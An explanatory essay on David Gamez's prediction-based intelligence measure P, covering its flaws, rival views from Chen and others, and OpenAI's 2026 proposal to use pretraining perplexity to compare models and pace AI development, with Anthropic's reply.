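Subtracting the chance score of 0.47 from each match lowers the random forecaster's score to about 0 and the perfect one's to about 53, which puts them in the right order. But a forecaster can still raise its score by adding noise to good predictions. Suppose it knows every answer but gives the right one a random probability between 0.8 and 1. Its average match is about 0.79, or 0.32 after the subtraction. If the computer stores each probability as a 16-bit number, the random digits keep C/L at about 0.85, and the score is about 270, five times what it would be without the noise.

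This happens because C measures the complexity of the forecasts, and noise is complex. Measuring the complexity of the outcomes instead would stop noise from raising the score, but it would give full marks to an agent that always forecasts one half for coin tosses. A record of tosses is incompressible, and this forecast matches the true probabilities perfectly, even though it is the simplest possible. Gamez's formula correctly gives this agent almost no credit.

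The 2025 measure takes account of both complexities, but its abstract does not give the equation that combines them. If the complexity of the forecasts still multiplies the score, adding noise still raises it. Capping the credit for a forecast's complexity at the complexity of the state it predicts would remove the noisy forecaster's advantage in the regular world. In a world of coin tosses, the forecaster could still raise its score by varying its forecasts slightly around one half, because the outcomes there are as complex as any forecast.

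### Large scores, internal counters and the choice of states

Pc has no practical upper limit. Gamez says the only maximum would be the ability to predict the past and future of every particle in the universe, so large systems in complex environments will get enormous scores. He suggests adding a logarithm to the equation for Pc to make the numbers more manageable. This would keep the agents in the same order, but it would damage the ratio scale that he wants. A score of 1,000,000 is a thousand times a score of 1,000, but its base-10 logarithm is only twice as large (6 compared with 3).

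He also describes a system that creates many internal variables, increases each by 1 at every time step, and correctly predicts their values. These predictions compress well, so they add little to the score in any one environment, but the system can make them in every environment. If they add half a point in each of 1,000 unrelated environments, they raise Pc by about 500 points. Gamez proposes weighting each internal state by how strongly it is connected to the environment, for instance by its mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. He warns that searching for the relevant connections could require checking an enormous number of combinations. The weighting might also undervalue abstract reasoning, since a mathematician working out a proof with closed eyes predicts little about the surroundings.

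The hardest problem to fix is deciding what counts as an internal state. A researcher could describe a brain by its neurons, groups of neurons, electromagnetic waves or blood, and would then have to decide which of these states are predictions, which are the things predicted, and which to ignore. In a computer, the programmer's variables seem the natural choice, but the researcher could also measure the memory chips or the electromagnetic waves they give off.

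The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness requires a similar choice, and Tononi proposes considering every level of description and using the one with the highest value. Gamez replies that there are effectively infinitely many levels. He considers this a serious objection to a theory of consciousness, because he thinks a system's consciousness cannot depend on how somebody describes it. He is less sure that intelligence is objective in this sense, and would often accept an estimate based on a reasonable choice of states. For small systems he suggests searching for the level with the highest intelligence, but with the 2021 formula this search could select the states that produce the noisiest forecasts.

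A reasonable choice of internal states may be enough to follow one maze agent as it learns, because the states stay the same throughout. Comparing species is harder because the formula adds up matches over all the internal states. An octopus described by thousands of groups of neurons and a human described by millions of single neurons would get very different scores even if neither predicted anything well. Unless researchers have a rule for choosing comparable states, a claim that a human is ten times as intelligent as an octopus could largely reflect how finely they divided the two brains.

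## Is accurate prediction enough, and what can it show about progress towards AGI?

Even if researchers had a rule for choosing internal states, people could still disagree about whether prediction, which is what P measures, amounts to intelligence. Gamez expects people who predict better to do better on tests such as Raven's matrices. If he is right, prediction and intelligence are correlated in people, but turning good predictions into intelligent behaviour could still require something else.

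Chen thinks that definitions of intelligence based on prediction explain a lot and are practical to test, but do not adequately explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. A weather model makes excellent forecasts but does not act on them, and few people would call it intelligent. Similarly, if two people both foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, their predictions are equally good, so they get the same P score. Chen instead proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, in which intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions, which he calls gainability.

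Gamez answers that he deliberately measures an agent's understanding apart from its goals and its power to achieve them, so he objects to rating a strong agent above a weak one that understands a task equally well. The person without an umbrella may enjoy the rain or may not own one. Gamez could say that the weather model is highly intelligent, but only about the weather.

Calling weather models intelligent sounds odd, but Chen's method could allow it. He judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Carnap thought a scientific definition could depart from ordinary usage if it was useful enough. Zoologists, for example, adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales, although people had long called whales fish. A definition that includes weather models could be acceptable on the same grounds, but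 P has not yet led to discoveries that would justify the change.

The umbrella is a harder case for Gamez. Suppose the second person owns an umbrella, wants to stay dry and foresees the rain, but never puts these facts together. This looks like a failure of intelligence. Gamez describes intelligence as understanding the environment and developing plans when he discusses his strong and weak agents, but P scores only predictions. He could reply that the person failed to predict getting wet. But planning also involves choosing which predictions to make, and P doesn't score the predictions that matter any higher than others. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict the board after any single move, but a good player also knows which of the many possible sequences are worth examining.

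Chen's addition would give credit for using predictions well, but somebody then has to decide what counts as a benefit. This is easy in the case of a person who wants to stay dry and much harder in the case of an octopus or a language model. His definition therefore brings back the difficulty Gamez tried to avoid by rejecting rewards.

In *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens define intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, driven by the reduction of uncertainty in a changing environment. An organism is well adapted if it is likely to survive and reproduce and, by analogy, an artificial system is well adapted if it is likely to persist and to replicate or spread information. They think that accurate prediction is central to such control but not sufficient for it, because a learner also has to adapt a general rule to work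 in a new situation. They argue that having a body and acting in the world make this possible, and that large language models are weak at it despite their skill at abstract prediction.

They also describe how action affects prediction. An agent can reduce its errors by improving its model of the world, but it can also change the world to fit its predictions or stay somewhere quiet. P's complexity factor gives little credit for such easy predictions. However, the 2025 version scores an agent as it interacts with its normal environment, so the agent's goals can still influence its score by affecting where it goes. An agent that stays in one corner could score lower than a bolder one with the same ability to learn. The 2021 version avoids this by exposing the agent to every distinct state.

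### Regulating AI by its predictions

Gamez thinks his measure could make discussions of AI risk clearer. He complains that they often treat intelligence as the achievement of goals, or as an abstract ability to solve problems in any field, from human psychology to global domination. In his account, a system is intelligent only relative to a set of environments, and nobody can test it in every environment. A P score therefore couldn't prove that a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. It could show how well the system predicts in the environments tested, but someone would still have to decide which environments AGI requires.

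Gamez suggests that researchers could use Pc and Pf to identify potentially threatening AI systems, and that governments could eventually use them in laws limiting how intelligent AI may be in different environments. Such a law might allow any score for predicting protein shapes but require special precautions above a certain score for hacking.

A developer could easily evade a limit on Pf by stopping training before the inspection, which would bring Pf down to zero. A limit on Pc would miss some of what makes a system dangerous. Suppose a company runs two copies of a model, one that only answers questions and one with internet access and the company's passwords. Both could have the same Pc for hacking, but the second could do far more damage. P excludes goals and the power to act by design, so a regulator would have to assess goals and power separately.

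In 2021 Gamez judged that machine-learning systems posed no threat to humanity because, although superhuman in their own areas, they had very low Pc in human psychology, the physical environment and computer hacking. He inferred these scores from how narrow the systems were and had not measured them. That reasoning no longer applies to language models, which learn from text about psychology, hacking and nearly everything else. Lorica (2026) wrote in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* on 6 December that improvements in how well models predict unseen data had accompanied advances in cybersecurity. This does not tell us any model's Pc for hacking, but by Gamez's reasoning, developers can no longer assume it is low.

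### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

The closest thing to a real trial of prediction as a measure of AI progress began on 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. There is no sign that he drew on Gamez's work. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a system to compress or, equivalently, predict a very large body of data. The two are equivalent because a compressor can give the shortest codes to the data to which a predictor assigns the highest probability.

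A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 at one position and 1/8 at the next. Its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as if it had guessed evenly among four tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

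The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.7.

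These differences look small. If the losses use natural logarithms, as in the formula above, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1 and raises the typical probability given to the correct token from about 37% to 47%. One could not infer from these figures that a model with a loss of 0.76 would be able to do new mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

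Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a turning point in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

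The cause of the acceleration is less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) for two years and then caught up, applying two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, we shouldn't expect the new rate to continue indefinitely. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

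He also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. For example, if a new scheme merges every two tokens into one, the same predictions give twice the loss per token, although the model is no worse at predicting the text. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) also reports that two indices of what the models can do show no break in trend to match the jump in prediction. On 5 December METR researchers hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. For instance, two models might predict the next token equally well, but one might benefit more from writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

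### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing limits on it.

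oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them. Loss does not register improvements from reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains models by rewarding good outputs. Developers can change the figure by altering how they set up the training or format the test. And a limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models supports the first point:

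| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The index is an internal version of one created by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, into a single score using a statistical method from educational testing. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check it, and the choice of benchmarks affects the size of the gaps. Even so, Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released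 almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to training done after pretraining.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He looked at reasoning models with published weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's public index rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov is not sure of, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

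This is strong evidence that perplexity is not a complete measure of ability, but weaker evidence against P, because the published losses describe models before reinforcement learning and Gamez would score the finished system. In 2025 he proposed treating an AI's output as its prediction. If o3 solves a mathematics problem that GPT-4o gets wrong, then o3 has made a better prediction of the answer, which could raise its P score.

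If every correct answer counts as an accurate prediction, as this defence assumes, the claim that intelligent systems predict well is close to true by definition. Gamez's hypothesis is more informative if prediction means something narrower, such as forecasting the next sensor reading or the next token. But o3 and GPT-4.5 are a counterexample to the next-token version, unless one rejects the index as a measure of intelligence.

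### How perplexity differs from P

Perplexity can be seen as a simple relative of P. If the environment is a body of text and the internal state is the next token the model will receive, both measures compare a probability forecast with what happens. P adds up results across environments and multiplies them by complexity factors, whereas perplexity uses one body of text and no complexity factor.

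The missing factor does not matter as long as every model reads the same text. But each company tests on its own code, and a company with very repetitive code would get a low loss from a mediocre model. oaoage reports that, as a result, only the slopes of different companies' curves are directly comparable, not the figures themselves. Gamez introduced his complexity factor to solve the same problem in the case of a system that watches a ticking clock. A public test on shared text would be a simpler solution, although developers would have to keep the text out of their training data.

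The two measures also score bad forecasts differently. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1%, its match under Gamez's formula is about 0.05. If it gives 0.01%, the match is about 0.005, which is only slightly worse. The corresponding loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. Perplexity therefore penalizes confident errors heavily, and adding noise to good forecasts worsens it on average, whereas noise can improve the score in the 2021 version of P.

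### Human benchmarks for AGI

People still judge claims about AGI mainly by comparing AI with humans. In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten broad abilities, including mathematics, reasoning and memory, each worth up to 10% of the total score. The list comes from a theory of human abilities that builds on the work of Raymond Cattell and John Carroll. In the original paper, they scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, though both models are now well behind the frontier.

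Shane Legg, who created universal intelligence with Hutter, also uses humans as the reference point when he forecasts AGI. He defines "Minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. In November 2026 he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Nobody can calculate Υ, so it would not help settle this forecast.

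Gamez would call both approaches Turing testing, since they give no credit for abilities that humans lack. Unlike P, however, both set a threshold for AGI. A model that scores 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test meets their definition of AGI, whereas no value of Pc marks the point at which a system becomes generally intelligent. Researchers could set such a threshold by measuring people in the same environments, but humans would then be the benchmark again.

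P could still add a record of how well a system predicts in each area. This record would keep rising after the system passed human level and would include areas where people cannot compete. So far Gamez has reported experiments only on small agents, and no P score for a frontier model appears to have been published. To produce one, a researcher would have to choose the environments and decide which of the model's internal states count as predictions. Next-token probabilities are an obvious choice for a model that completes text. For an agent that spends hours writing and running software, much of what it expects to happen may never appear in its output as a probability.
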